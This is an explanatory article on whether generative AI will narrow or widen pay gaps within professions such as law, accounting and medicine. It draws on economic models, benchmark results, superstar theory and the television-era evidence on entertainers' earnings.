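# Will AI hollow out routine professional work and concentrate earnings at the top?

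## Professional pay, routine work and rents

Professions such as law, accounting, consulting and medicine pay well on average, but earnings within them vary widely. An equity partner, who owns a share of a large law firm and its profits, may earn far more than a salaried lawyer in a small-town practice who holds the same licence. Generative AI, software that produces text, analysis and computer code on request, now does some of the work these professions used to give to junior staff. Economists and practitioners disagree about who will benefit. Some expect pay within professions to even out, while others expect the gains to go to a small number of senior people, to clients, or to the companies that sell AI.

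### Professions and routine work

A profession is an occupation that requires long training in specialised knowledge and sells advice or treatment whose quality clients cannot easily judge. Law, medicine and public accounting also require a licence, which limits who may compete for the work. Management consulting requires no licence, but this section includes it because the large consulting firms recruit, train and promote people much as law firms do.

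Routine professional work requires professional training and can be difficult, but it follows known patterns. Examples include first drafts, document review and standard checks on a set of accounts. In *AI and jobs*, a review of research on AI and employment, Del Rio-Chanona, Ernst and colleagues (2025) sort tasks by how much knowledge they require, how unclear the goal is, how far they depend on other tasks, and how much context the worker needs. A task is complex if it scores high on at least three of these. By that test, the first draft of an ordinary office lease is simple. It takes legal knowledge, but the goal is clear, the draft depends little on other tasks, and most of the necessary facts are in the file. Advising a company on whether to sue a supplier it depends on scores high on all four.

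Lawyers often draw a similar line between "intelligence" and "judgment". *From up or out to up and out*, an April 2026 essay by Anthea Roberts and David Wilkins from the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession, takes the distinction from the investor Julien Bek. Contract review, due diligence and first-pass research count as intelligence because they follow rules, however complicated. Judgment comes from years of practice. Roberts and Wilkins expect AI to take over the rule-based work and leave people the work that needs judgment, though they leave open whether there will be enough of that work for everyone.

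### Measuring a pay gap

Earnings dispersion is how spread out earnings are within a group. A common measure is the 90/10 ratio, which divides pay at the 90th percentile (the level that 90% of the group earn less than) by pay at the 10th. Suppose these are $240,000 and $80,000 in some profession, so the ratio is 3 and the gap is $160,000. If pay at the 10th percentile then rises by 50%, to $120,000, and pay at the 90th rises by 40%, to $336,000, the ratio falls to 2.8 but the gap grows to $216,000. Whether dispersion has risen or fallen therefore depends on whether it is measured by the ratio or the dollar gap.

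The 90/10 ratio also misses changes at the very top, so measuring whether earnings are concentrating in a few hands requires the top 1% share. In a group of 100 lawyers where 99 earn an average of $150,000 and one earns $1m, the top earner receives about 6% of the total. If that lawyer's income rises to $5m and nothing else changes, the top 1% share rises to about 25% while the 90/10 ratio stays the same.

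AI can narrow gaps in performance without narrowing gaps in pay. Most experiments on AI at work measure the speed or quality of what people produce. An AI tool may bring a weak drafter's contracts close to the standard of a strong drafter's, but what each of them earns depends on the employer, the clients and how many other people can now do the job.

Part of what professionals earn is economic rent, meaning earnings above what is needed to keep a person or firm in the same work. A surgeon who earns $500,000 but would keep operating for $300,000 receives $200,000 in rent. Rent can come from scarce talent, a licence, a reputation or market power. It can shift from professionals to others without anyone leaving the job. If lower fees cut the surgeon's income to $350,000, the surgeon keeps operating and patients or their insurers save $150,000. AI could reduce the rent that comes from knowing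 things few others know, and increase the rent of people whose judgment is hard to replace or of companies that own the models.

### Four different gaps

The question of whether AI will concentrate earnings runs together several comparisons, and they need not move the same way.

The narrowest gap is between peers who do the same job, such as two third-year associates (salaried junior lawyers) in one department. Experiments mostly concern this gap, and several have found that the least skilled or least experienced workers in an occupation gain most from AI. GovAI's *AI's Impact on Income Inequality in the US*, a commentary from an AI governance research organisation, warns against reading too much into these findings, because high earners may benefit more from AI than low earners, and later automation may shift income from labour to the owners of capital, whatever happens among peers.

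AI could also widen the pay gap between juniors and seniors. A firm could use it to bring its slowest associates up to the level of its fastest, find that it needs fewer associates, and share the savings among its partners. Pay among the remaining associates would be more equal, but partners would be further ahead of them. Neither comparison would include people who never got a job at the firm.

Leading firms also pay more than ordinary ones. New lawyers' salaries in the United States cluster at two levels, a higher one at large firms and a lower one at most other employers. The gap may close if AI lets small firms take on cases that used to require a large staff. It may just as well widen if the leading firms have better data, better-known names and the money to build their own systems.

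The last gap is between the profession and outsiders, who include clients, the companies that supply AI and the investors behind them. LawFuel's *Harvey Gets Harvey Specter. Legora Gets a Judge and a Law* (2026) reports valuations of $15.5bn for Harvey, which sells AI tools to law firms, and $5.6bn for its Swedish rival Legora. Both depend on language models that other companies own. In the Harvard Law School Center on the Legal Profession's *Harvey's strategic evolution*, Roberts and Wilkins note that the model makers have begun to sell directly to particular industries, and say they do not know whether specialist legal suppliers can hold their position. Pay within the profession could become more equal simply because money had gone to outsiders and partners had lost the most.

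### The partnership pyramid

The gap between juniors and seniors depends heavily on how professional firms make money. Many firms are pyramids, with a few equity partners at the top and a broad base of salaried staff. Roberts and Wilkins describe the base as subsidising the top, since many juniors do high-volume work at lower margins and their revenue supports a small number of partners. Under the "up or out" rule that accompanies this structure, juniors either win promotion or leave, and new recruits replace them.

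Leverage is the number of fee-earning staff per equity partner, together with the profit that partners make on the staff's work. Suppose one partner has four associates. Each brings in $1.2m a year in fees and costs the firm $0.6m in salary, office space and other expenses. The partner then earns $0.6m on each associate, or $2.4m in all, not counting fees from the partner's own work.

If the firm adopts an AI system that doubles how much work an associate can do, what happens to the $2.4m also depends on factors other than the technology. The figures below, like those above, are invented.

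| Case | Fees | Cost of associates | AI bill | Left for the partner |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Four associates, no AI | $4.8m | $2.4m | none | $2.4m |
| Two associates do the same work with AI, fees unchanged | $4.8m | $1.2m | $0.2m | $3.4m |
| Two associates do the same work with AI, clients pay half | $2.4m | $1.2m | $0.2m | $1.0m |
| Two associates do the same work with AI, fees unchanged, AI supplier charges more | $4.8m | $1.2m | $1.2m | $2.4m |
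| Four associates do twice the work with AI, same fee per job | $9.6m | $2.4m | $0.4m | $6.8m |

If the firm cuts its staff and keeps its fees, the partner gains $1m and two associates lose their jobs. But clients who pay by the hour, or who know what the work now costs, may insist on paying less, which would leave the partner much worse off. An AI supplier with no serious competitor can also raise its price until the partner is back to earning $2.4m. Keeping all four associates busy looks best for everyone in the firm, but it requires clients who want twice as much legal work and a partner who can supervise it all. Economists call the limit on supervision the span of control, meaning the number of workers whose hard questions one senior expert can handle. Each of the four associates would bring in $2.4m for the same $0.6m, and might reasonably ask for a rise.

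Law360 Pulse's *How A Partner-Only Law Firm Uses AI To Replace Associates* reports on a firm that Michael Pierson and Joel M. Ferdinand founded with only partners, where AI does the associates' work. Such a firm has no leverage in the usual sense of associates working under each partner, and no juniors who might one day become partners.

### What AI can do as of December 2026

METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI systems, tracks a model's "time horizon", which is how long a skilled person would take to do tasks that the model completes half the time. In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. METR updated its findings in November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026). *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* (Faisal, 2026) reports that recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week,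 and that this length is doubling roughly every 3.6 months. That trend holds for work with a checkable answer, such as coding and mathematics, and the human times for the new tasks are mostly estimates.

Models do worse where nobody can check the answer mechanically. According to Faisal, METR asked models to design evaluations for its own research, and its staff found none of the evaluations good enough. The best attempt, by Anthropic's Opus 5.5, was "borderline above the bar", whereas every model had been clearly below it a year earlier.

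Professional work shows the same unevenness. Mercor, which hires professionals to help train and test AI, gave 12 junior accountants simplified versions of tasks from its accounting benchmark. *Human Baselines for Benchmarks* (Barton, 2026) reports that the accountants averaged about 37% and mostly took between half an hour and three hours per attempt. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5 got all 20 of its attempts right, each in under ten minutes. Eighteen months earlier, the best models had scored below the average accountant. On longer assignments in corporate law, consulting and investment banking, which take a person several hours, the leading model scores 75.5%, according to Mercor's *APEX Benchmarks*.

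Models score much lower on harder tests. On *GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and Patel, 2026), a benchmark of frontier-level work in eleven fields, including law and finance, the best model scored 12%. Any senior accountant would recognise some of the failures. In a case from Surge AI's *DAYJOB* (2026), a client who had moved out of her flat in August 2024 asked whether to sell it in October 2026 or January 2027. The AI agent correctly told her that either date would preserve a tax break on up to $250,000 of gains. It did not mention that she would lose the break if the sale slipped past the end of August 2027, which a good adviser would have told her without being asked.

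The AI companies' own figures also suggest caution in applying benchmark results to office work. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) compares its systems to a research intern. They carry out well-defined tasks, including some that would take a skilled researcher a few days, while people set priorities and judge the results. *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (Udinmwen, 2026) reports that OpenAI's agents complete 46% of two-to-four-hour research tasks without help. They complete 79% of checks on training runs but fail three-quarters of the complex coding tasks in one area. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, Naam (2026) uses the companies' own data to estimate the length of tasks that AI completes 80% of the time, instead of half the time. He gets about 16 minutes for OpenAI and nine for Google, and calculates that extrapolations from METR's chart are 33 and 41 times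 longer. Naam acknowledges objections to the comparison, including that some of the tasks may have been impossible. Still, a stricter standard is closer to what a law firm or a hospital needs, because someone there has to find the errors before they reach a client or patient.

The boundary of routine work can therefore move quickly. In a year and a half, the accounting tasks in Mercor's test went from too hard for the best models to trivial for them. A study of lawyers using a chatbot in 2023 measured the effect of that chatbot, and later models may have different effects. A firm that decides today which work to give to machines and which to people will probably have to revise that decision.

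### Automating and complementary use

AI use is automating when the system does a task in place of a person, and complementary when it helps a person do it. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues give self-checkout machines as an example of automation and an autopilot, with a pilot still in the cockpit, as an example of complementary use. In a professional firm, which of these applies often depends on the worker. A system that drafts contracts for a partner to correct complements the partner but automates the work of the associate who used to write the drafts.

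Using AI to complement workers does not always raise their pay either. Del Rio-Chanona and colleagues explain that wages can rise when technology takes over the less expert part of a job and demand for specialists grows. When technology lets more people do the expert part, employment may grow but wages can fall, because employers have more qualified applicants to choose from. For example, if a bookkeeper becomes able to do an accountant's work, the bookkeeper may be better off and the accountant worse off.

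### Where the four views part

One view is that AI narrows pay gaps by bringing weaker and junior workers closer to the standard of the best. A second is that a few experts will serve most of the market, because AI lets them reach many more clients at little extra cost. A third is that senior experts gain while AI replaces juniors. A fourth is that professionals as a group keep little of the gain, because clients pay lower fees and AI suppliers take much of the rest through the prices they charge.

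Pay gaps will narrow only if weaker workers gain more than stronger ones on the work that firms sell, and employers pay for the improvement instead of hiring fewer people. How far earnings concentrate among a few experts depends on how much work one person can oversee and answer for, and on whether clients will accept less of a famous expert's time. Whether AI replaces juniors depends on whether demand grows fast enough to keep them busy, and on how soon AI starts to do the seniors' work as well. How much of the gain goes to clients and AI suppliers depends on how hard firms compete on price, and on how many companies can offer a model good enough for the job.

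## The view that AI narrows pay differences

Doctors and lawyers earn a lot partly because few other people can do their work. If AI let nurses diagnose more illnesses and paralegals draft more contracts, more people could compete for that work, and the pay gap between them and the experts would shrink. The labour economist David Autor argued in *AI Could Actually Help Rebuild The Middle Class* (2024) that AI can combine rules and information with what workers have learned on the job, so that people with some training could make decisions that now fall to elite experts. His examples are medical care, legal documents, software and university teaching.

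Autor described his thesis as "not a forecast but an argument about what is possible". It concerns the middle of the labour market more than the bottom, because AI's advice is most useful to someone who knows enough to judge it. A nurse practitioner (a nurse with advanced training who treats patients directly) may notice that a suggested diagnosis does not fit the patient, while someone with no medical training probably would not.

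### Which tasks the machine takes

In *Expertise*, Autor and Thompson (2025) model when technology opens a job to newcomers and when it does not. They assume that a worker can do every task up to a certain level of difficulty and none above it, and that whoever holds a job must do all the tasks in it that machines do not.

If machines take over a job's easy tasks, people who were good only at those tasks no longer qualify for the job, so the workforce shrinks and pay rises. Pay falls and the workforce grows if machines take over the hard tasks instead, because more people can then do the job. This might happen in accounting if bookkeepers became able to do accountants' work.

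Accounting clerks and inventory clerks in the United States both did much routine work that computers later took over, but their pay moved in opposite directions. In 1980 accounting clerks averaged $13.07 an hour and inventory clerks $14.30, after adjusting for inflation. Computers then took over the accounting clerks' basic bookkeeping and left them the problems that required thought. By 2018 their pay had risen 39%, to $18.17, and their number had fallen from 1.62m to 1.11m. For inventory clerks, scanners and stock systems took over tracking and pricing, which had been the hard part of the job, and left the counting and shelving. Their pay fell 13%, to $12.43, while their number grew from 538,000 to 1.48m.

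In *Beyond Job Displacement*, Autor and Thompson (2026) found the same pattern across 303 US occupations. They compared official job descriptions from 1977 and 2018 to see which tasks had disappeared. They rated the expertise each task required by the vocabulary used to describe it, on the theory that rare words tied to one field indicate specialised knowledge. When an occupation's required expertise rose by one standard deviation, its pay rose by 18%. They acknowledge that the number of accounting clerks could also have fallen because better software let fewer clerks meet all the demand for bookkeeping. But weaker demand for clerks would normally lower their pay, and it rose.

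The pay gap between inventory clerks and accounting clerks widened as computers spread. Inventory clerks went from earning 9% more than accounting clerks to earning about a third less. In the professions, too, office software mostly took over easy tasks such as filing and data entry, which by the model's logic raised professional pay. The argument that AI will narrow pay differences therefore depends on AI being different from earlier software.

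Autor and Thompson give a reason to think AI narrows pay differences. Older software could only follow rules that a programmer had written down, and experts cannot put much of what they know into rules. AI systems learn from examples, so they can take over tasks that depend on judgment. If AI can diagnose complex conditions, doctors lose their near-monopoly on diagnosis and their pay may fall. Nurse practitioners and physician assistants could then earn more by taking on work that only doctors do now, if regulations allow it.

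The same reasoning can predict wider pay gaps within a profession. Writing basic code is easy for a senior software engineer but hard for a junior. A tool that writes it will tend to raise senior pay and lower starting pay, though it may also let more people into the field. Software that drafts contracts could similarly raise pay for law partners and lower it for associates.

### The race between productivity and entry

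Easier entry pushes experts' pay down, but AI also makes experts more productive, which pushes it up. *Generative AI and Occupational Entry Barriers* (Hosseini and Lichtinger, 2026) uses a model to compare the size of these effects. Its results are predictions, not measurements of pay since AI arrived.

They start by estimating how many more people could do each job with AI's help, which they call the job's potential supply shift. The language model GPT-5.2 rated the expertise required for each of 19,265 tasks in 923 US occupations on a scale from 1 to 5, and estimated how many months of training a typical adult would need for each task. They average these training times across an occupation's tasks to get its entry requirement in months.

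Hosseini and Lichtinger then removed about a fifth of the tasks, those that AI could do at least 80% of. They had GPT-5.2 rate the remaining tasks again as if the worker had an AI assistant. The share of tasks rated 4, or "high expertise", fell from 30% to 8%. Finally, they counted how many more workers meet each occupation's new requirement. They had no direct measure of workers' expertise, so they assumed that people have the level their current job requires. For the average occupation, the newly qualified workers amount to 11% of the whole workforce.

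This index distinguishes between jobs that score similarly on the usual measures of AI exposure, which estimate how much of an occupation's work AI can do or speed up. University teaching assistants and aerospace engineers have similar shares of tasks that AI could automate. For teaching assistants, these tasks include grading and preparing course material, which are among the harder parts of the job, and automating them makes nearly 30% of the workforce newly qualified for it. For engineers, they are mostly tasks like record-keeping, and automating them makes almost nobody newly qualified. Engineers also benefit because few people have slightly less expertise than they do, so lowering the expertise required qualifies hardly anyone else. The same is true of most occupations in the top tenth by expertise.

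AI saves about 17% of working time in the average occupation, and more in expert ones. The predicted effects on the 90/10 pay ratio across occupations, converted from logarithms, are as follows.

| Case | 90/10 pay ratio |
|---|---|
| Before AI | 3.17 |
| AI only lowers entry requirements | 2.90 |
| AI only raises productivity | 3.88 |
| Both | 3.46 |

In the model, lower entry requirements narrow pay differences, as Autor's argument implies, but the effect of productivity is larger, so the pay ratio rises overall. The model also gives everyone in an occupation the same wage, so it can compare lawyers with paralegals but cannot show whether associates are catching up with partners.

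Hosseini and Lichtinger warn that their ratings of work with AI are hard to check. Different language models produce very similar ratings of the expertise tasks require today, but their predictions of what AI will change could all be wrong.

### Making tasks simpler

In *Task-Specific Technical Change and Comparative Advantage*, Althoff and Reichardt (2026) predict that AI will narrow pay differences. In their model, AI can speed up a task, do it without a person, or lower the skill a person needs to do it. Nearly all the narrowing comes from this last effect, which they call simplification.

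The model scores skills from 1 to 7. A worker whose skill falls short of what a task requires is less productive, and the penalty grows with the square of the shortfall. For a worker who is *s* points short in one skill, output on the task is multiplied by

exp(−0.044 × *s*²)

A worker who is one point short of the requirement loses about 4% of output, and one who is two points short loses about 16%. If AI lowers the requirement by one point, a worker who was two points short becomes one point short and produces about 14% more. A worker who already met the requirement gains nothing.

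Althoff and Reichardt derived the figure of 0.044 from the National Longitudinal Survey of Youth 1979, a long-running US survey that records people's test scores when young and their later jobs and wages. To estimate the loss from a skill shortfall, they compared people whose skills matched their work with people whose skills fell short.

No such record exists for the effects of AI, so Althoff and Reichardt used language models to estimate them. For each of 19,530 tasks, the models estimated how much time AI saves, whether it can do the task alone and how far it lowers the skill required, under slow, moderate and rapid AI progress. Althoff and Reichardt also had two economists rate the skills that tasks in their own occupation require, and the economists' average ratings had a correlation of 0.70 with the models' ratings.

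In job advertisements since 2022, employers have asked for less specialised knowledge in the occupations where the model predicts the most simplification. This supports the idea that AI lowers skill requirements, but it does not show what has happened to pay.

Althoff and Reichardt predict that moderate progress in AI will raise average wages by 28% and reduce the ratio of wages at the 90th percentile to those at the 10th by 24%. They predict the largest gains for low earners and gains close to zero at the 99th percentile. If AI did not simplify tasks, inequality would rise slightly. In Stanford's *Lower-skilled workers could earn more in an AI world*, Althoff says the research highlights "the more optimistic case".

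The average gain of 28% depends on the assumption that everyone adopts AI at no cost. In practice, training people and reorganising their work takes time, and less-educated workers have been slower to start using AI. When Althoff and Reichardt add adoption costs, estimated from surveys of AI use in 2024, the average gain shrinks to 0.3%. The 90/10 ratio still falls, by 15%.

Several professions do badly even in the version without those costs. Verbal skills lose the most value, and law, philosophy and political science are among the degrees that lose ground. Legal work ranks third from the bottom of 22 occupational groups for growth in total pay. Total pay falls in business and financial operations, the group that includes accountants and management consultants. For the narrower category that contains consultants, the model predicts flat wages and 3% fewer jobs.

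Practitioners who diagnose and treat patients do better. Their wages rise by 27%, about the average, and their number grows by 11%. But this category includes registered nurses as well as doctors, so the 27% figure could hide a narrowing of the pay gap between them.

### Why the two models disagree

The models disagree partly because they make different assumptions about customers. When AI makes an occupation's work cheaper, buyers may want much more of it, and the workers then keep much of the gain as higher pay. If buyers want only a little more, most of the gain goes to the buyers as lower prices. Economists measure this response with the elasticity of substitution, which is higher when buyers switch more readily to whatever has become cheaper. Hosseini and Lichtinger set it at 5, and Althoff and Reichardt at 1.57.

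Suppose AI cuts the time needed for an occupation's work by 17%, and the number of workers stays the same. In Hosseini and Lichtinger's equations, the occupation's wage rises by about 16% if the elasticity is 5, but only 7% if it is 1.57. Newcomers also lower wages more at the lower value. The lower value has better support, since it is the midpoint of two published estimates for occupations, 1.34 and 1.81. This makes a narrowing of pay differences between occupations more plausible than the table suggests.

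Althoff and Reichardt's model is also too optimistic because it leaves out unemployment. Simplifying a task helps weaker workers only while employers still pay people to do it. Althoff and Reichardt estimate that AI can already do all 12 of a telemarketer's tasks, which leaves little to simplify. Yet in their rapid scenario, where AI can automate more tasks, the 90/10 ratio falls even further, by 33%. Everyone who loses a job in the model finds another, so the ratio doesn't reflect people left with no earnings. Autor and Thompson point out that teams of people and computers were briefly the best chess players, until the people no longer improved the computers' play. If professional work goes the same way, AI may help junior staff catch up for a few years and then replace them.

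### Lower pay at the top

The pay gap between doctors and nurses can narrow because nurses earn more, doctors earn less, or both. In a second model, Hosseini and Lichtinger follow workers as they change occupations. In this model, AI cuts the average retraining time from 1.15 years to 0.89 but doesn't change productivity or demand. In the long run, the number of lawyers and judges grows by 136% and their wages fall by about 17%. The number of financial specialists, including accountants, grows by 34% and their wages fall by 6%.

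Low-paid workers gain much less than lawyers lose. As people leave warehouses and shops for better jobs, wages in the occupations they leave generally rise by 1% to 5%. Some of those who move gain more. For example, a paralegal who becomes a lawyer may earn more than before, even after lawyers' pay has fallen. The adjustment is slow. Half of the narrowing happens within five years and 80% within nine.

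Althoff and Reichardt's version with adoption costs similarly implies that if average wages rise by only 0.3% while low earners catch up, raises for some people must come with pay cuts for others.

Pay at the top can also grow more slowly than average without falling. Althoff and Reichardt point to radiologists, whose field has adopted AI widely. Between 2016 and 2024, the number of radiologists in the United States grew by 23%, compared with 10% for all occupations. Their wages rose by 30%, compared with 37% for all occupations. This fits the prediction that easier work brings more workers and slower pay growth. But radiology is only one occupation, and demand for scans and the number of training places also affect radiologists' pay.

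### Barriers set by law

AI may enable a nurse practitioner to diagnose a disease without making it legal for her to do so. A licensed profession can keep its entry rules even after the skills it requires become easier to learn, and Autor and Thompson expect "medical guilds" to resist competition from nurses.

The models handle licensing badly. Hosseini and Lichtinger give each occupation a fixed measure of how hard it is to enter, partly to reflect licensing, but multiply it by retraining time. If AI cuts retraining time by a quarter, the cost of entry also falls by a quarter, even where the main obstacle is a legal requirement. An American law degree usually takes three years, however fast an AI tutor can teach. Their predicted 136% rise in the number of lawyers is therefore probably much too high unless the rules change. Althoff and Reichardt leave licences out and assume the same basic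 cost, equivalent to a 29% wage loss, for any change of occupation.

If the law keeps newcomers out while AI makes licensed professionals more productive, the most relevant row of the table is the one where AI only raises productivity, and the pay ratio rises from 3.17 to 3.88. Autor's argument is stronger for management consulting, where anyone may set up in business, and for people who already hold the same licence. For example, AI can narrow the performance gap between two associates in a law firm if it helps the weaker one more, as it has in several experiments. Paralegals are in between. AI can make them more productive without any change in the law, because they can already draft documents under a lawyer's supervision, but they still depend on a law firm to sell the work and set their pay.

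## The view that a few experts will serve most of the market

In Hosseini and Lichtinger's model, every lawyer earns the same wage, but real lawyers with the same licence and similar ability can earn very different amounts. In *The Economics of Superstars* (1981), the economist Sherwin Rosen argued that small differences in talent can produce large differences in income if the best sellers can serve a large market at little extra cost. Economists call this the superstar effect. Rosen wrote mostly about performers and authors, but applied to AI, his theory suggests that the most sought-after lawyers, consultants and doctors could advise far more clients than they now have time to meet.

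### Rosen's model

The model requires that buyers find lesser talent a poor substitute for greater talent. Adam Smith, Esq., a law-firm consultancy's blog, quotes Rosen's remark that a succession of mediocre singers "does not add up to a single outstanding performance". The model also requires that one seller can serve many buyers at little extra cost. A singer who records a song does the same work whether a thousand people or a million hear it.

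Rosen's price equation is

p(z) = vz − s

Here *z* is the quality of a seller's service and *p* is the price. The buyer also spends time and trouble worth *s* on each purchase, whatever its quality, so the full cost per unit of quality is (p + s)/z. Buyers choose the seller for whom this is lowest, so every seller who stays in business has to match the same value, *v*. Rearranging (p + s)/z = v gives the equation. Because *s* does not fall when quality falls, a seller who is 10% worse has to charge more than 10% less.

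A seller takes on clients until serving one more would cost as much as the fee brings in. Better sellers charge more, so they reach that point later and serve more people. Because price and the number of clients both rise with quality, revenue is convex in talent, meaning that each further step in quality adds more revenue than the last.

Suppose *v* is $100, *s* is $500, and each extra client costs an adviser $5 more to serve than the one before. A new technology then cuts that $5 to $0.50. All the advisers now want more clients, and competition among them pushes *v* down, say to $75.

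| Adviser's quality | Price before | Clients before | Revenue before | Price after | Clients after | Revenue after |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $500 | 100 | $50,000 | $250 | 500 | $125,000 |
| 9 | $400 | 80 | $32,000 | $175 | 350 | $61,250 |
| 6 | $100 | 20 | $2,000 | none | none | none |

The best adviser is 11% better than the next, but brings in 56% more revenue before the change and about twice as much afterwards. The weakest adviser has to leave the business, because clients would not think the service worth their time even if it were free. If *v* had stayed at $100, the dollar gap in revenue between the top two would still have grown tenfold, but the ratio would not have changed.

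Lawyers' fees can follow the same logic. In a $10m dispute, a lawyer who wins 95% of the time is worth $0.5m more to the client than one who wins 90%. Even if neither lawyer's skill changes, that difference grows to $5m over 10 such cases and $50m over 100.

Clients would pay at most these amounts extra, and an adviser can charge them only if few others win as often. Epoch AI's *The economics of superstar AI researchers* (2026) makes a similar point about the people who build AI models. The best-paid earn over $30m a year, more than ten times what most of their colleagues get. Suppose a laboratory can run only ten large experiments at once. An outstanding researcher learns something from three of them, and a very good one from two. Hiring more very good researchers adds little, because they learn from the same two experiments. But a laboratory that already has several outstanding researchers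 would not pay much for another.

### Television as a test

Economists had little causal evidence for Rosen's theory until *Technical Change and Superstar Effects* (Koenig, 2021) studied the arrival of television in the United States. Before television, successful entertainers typically played to a few hundred people at a time. Early stations had to film live and close to their antennas, so a new station gave local performers a much larger audience. The federal government used fixed characteristics such as population to decide which places would get stations first.

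Koenig used census data from 1940 to 1970 on actors, athletes, dancers, musicians and other entertainers in 722 local labour markets. He compared how their earnings changed in places that gained a television station and places that did not.

A new television station roughly doubled the share of local entertainers whose pay put them in the top 1% of all US earners, from about 4% to about 8%. The number of entertainers between the 95th and 99th percentiles of US pay rose by about half, though the estimate is too imprecise to rule out no change. The number fell at every level from the 25th percentile to the 90th, and more entertainers were in low-paid work. Total entertainer employment fell by about 13% in places that could receive a television signal.

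A pause in licensing helps to show that television caused these changes. In 1948 the regulator found an error in its model of signal interference and stopped issuing licences for four years. Top entertainers' incomes did not rise in places that had been next in line for a station. In places that did have stations, top incomes among doctors, engineers and managers did not rise either, as they probably would have in a general local boom.

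The effect also disappeared after the videotape recorder arrived in 1956 and filming moved to national centres. Korla Pandit, an organist who had become a local star on Los Angeles television, reportedly went back to giving piano lessons and playing at events such as mall openings.

Television mostly rewarded people who were already successful. Of the future television stars Koenig traced in the 1940 census, about 60% were already in the top tenth of earners. Koenig's summary, *The rise of TV shows how technological change can lead to superstar wages*, reports that pay gaps grew most where there was more competition for talent. This makes sense because a performer whom only one station wants to hire cannot demand much of the money a larger audience brings in.

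In the American Economic Association's *Testing the "superstar hypothesis"* (2023), Koenig says that superstar effects do not arise where two mediocre people can achieve as much as one very good person. This probably rules them out for much legal document review, since two average reviewers can get through at least as many files as one excellent reviewer. They are more likely in advocacy, where two average advocates are a poorer substitute for an excellent one.

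### What AI can copy

Most professionals serve clients one at a time, which limits the superstar effect. Any number of people can watch the same film, but a plumber can fix only one sink at a time. Epoch AI compares pay in several occupations and finds that pay at the 90th percentile is 4.2 times the median for actors and 1.4 times the median for truck drivers.

AI makes some professional services more like films. Fortune's *European bank UBS is seeing strong demand for AI-generated video avatars* (2025) reports that the Swiss bank makes AI video avatars of analysts who agree to it. UBS was publishing about 50,000 documents a year but only about 1,000 videos, because its studios could not make more. Finextra's *UBS rolls out AI avatars of its analysts* gives the new target as 5,000 videos. The avatars save analysts time in the studio, but the analysts still do the research, and any number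 of clients could already read their reports, so the effect on who earns what is probably small.

The law firm A&O Shearman has gone further and worked with Harvey to build its lawyers' expertise into AI agents. The agents analyse antitrust filings, review loan agreements, and work on cybersecurity and setting up investment funds. The firm says they do in minutes what used to take several hours. It sells them to clients and other law firms, and takes a share of the software revenue. Once the loan agent exists, serving a hundred customers costs little more than serving ten, much as Rosen's model requires.

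Building such tools takes a lot of the experts' time. A&O Shearman has committed $1.1bn to AI, and LawFuel's *A&O Shearman's $1.1bn AI Bet Is Paid Mostly in Billable Hours* (2026) reports that most of this is lawyers' time rather than cash. A large firm can spread that cost over more clients than a small one, so tools that can be copied cheaply may favour large firms even if their lawyers are no better.

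AI may also favour firms over their stars. A partner who moves to a rival takes clients and reputation along, but the firm keeps the software. How much the partner earns from it depends on what the partner and the firm agreed beforehand and, as with Koenig's entertainers, on whether other employers are bidding.

Selling copies can also reduce the advantage that made them valuable. If both sides of a loan negotiation use the same agent, neither gains an edge from it. ABA Journal's *Should law firms share AI tools with their clients and peers?* quotes Helen Fan, chief AI officer of MagStone Law, as saying that most firms are afraid of clients using AI or of licensing their "secret sauce" to other firms. Cooley, by contrast, is giving a group of new startups free use of a workspace it built with Legora. The software may be worth more to Cooley as a way to attract clients than as a product.

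### Limits on how many clients one expert can serve

When AI cannot do the work alone, the expert's time limits how much gets done. Suppose a partner works 2,000 hours a year and spends 200 on each case, which allows 10 cases. If AI took over half of those hours, the partner could handle 20. To reach the 100 cases in the earlier example, AI would have to take over 90% of the hours, leaving 20 per case for meeting the client, deciding strategy and appearing in court, and a two-week trial alone would take more than that.

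Hourly billing also limits what one expert can earn. LawFuel's *BigLaw Billing Rates Hit $3,000 as Judge Pushes Back* (2026) reports that a US judge cut one partner's rate from $3,000 an hour to $1,600. Even at $3,000, a partner who bills 2,000 hours a year brings in $6m. To earn much more by serving more clients, a partner would have to charge differently, such as through a fixed fee or a share of what the client wins, or profit from other people's work.

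Unlike singers, who can sell records to anyone, lawyers also have to turn away some clients because of conflicts of interest. A lawyer cannot normally act for both sides of a dispute or sue a current client, and the restriction usually covers the lawyer's whole firm. It limits the firm more as its market share grows. If a firm already advises 40 of the 100 largest companies in a country, an opponent picked at random from that group has a 40% chance of being a client.

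Confidentiality makes the most valuable part of an expert's knowledge hard to copy. A law partner who has seen fifty secret settlements can draw on them to estimate what a case is worth without revealing their terms. Putting those agreements into software that other clients use could expose the terms.

Someone also has to be liable for mistakes. AI models were beating radiologists on some benchmarks by 2017, but Garicano (2025) notes in *The Economics of Superabundant AI* that liability and the variety of real cases still keep a person involved in every case. An expert who signs off 100 cases instead of 10 takes on about ten times the risk of being sued, and a software fault could affect many of those cases at once.

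### If AI is nearly as good as the expert

AI can bring an expert's work to more people, as television did for performers, but it can also do some of that work itself. If it raises every adviser to near-expert quality, less talented advisers become better substitutes for more talented ones, and the superstar effect weakens.

Suppose AI raises the weaker adviser's success rate from 90% to 94% and the stronger one's from 95% to 95.5%. The gap shrinks from 5 points to 1.5, and the remaining 1.5 points are worth $150,000 in a $10m dispute. The table shows the total value of the stronger adviser's advantage.

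| Cases per year | Gap of 5 points | Gap of 1.5 points |
|---|---|---|
| 10 | $5m | $1.5m |
| 20 | $10m | $3m |
| 100 | $50m | $15m |

If AI also lets the stronger adviser take 100 cases a year instead of 10, the value of the edge rises from $5m to $15m. If it allows only 20, the value falls to $3m. With the smaller gap, the adviser needs at least 34 cases a year for the edge to be worth more than the original $5m.

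The superstar view has a serious problem. AI tends to save experts the most time on work it does well, such as reviewing standard loan agreements, but other advisers can use AI to catch up on that same work. AI probably saves the best partner much less time on work where that partner still stands out, such as a hostile takeover.

Garicano's model supports the objection in one case. If AI is capable and almost free but every task still needs a person, wages move closer together because deep knowledge adds less when everyone has such good help. Wages still differ, since more skilled people succeed more often.

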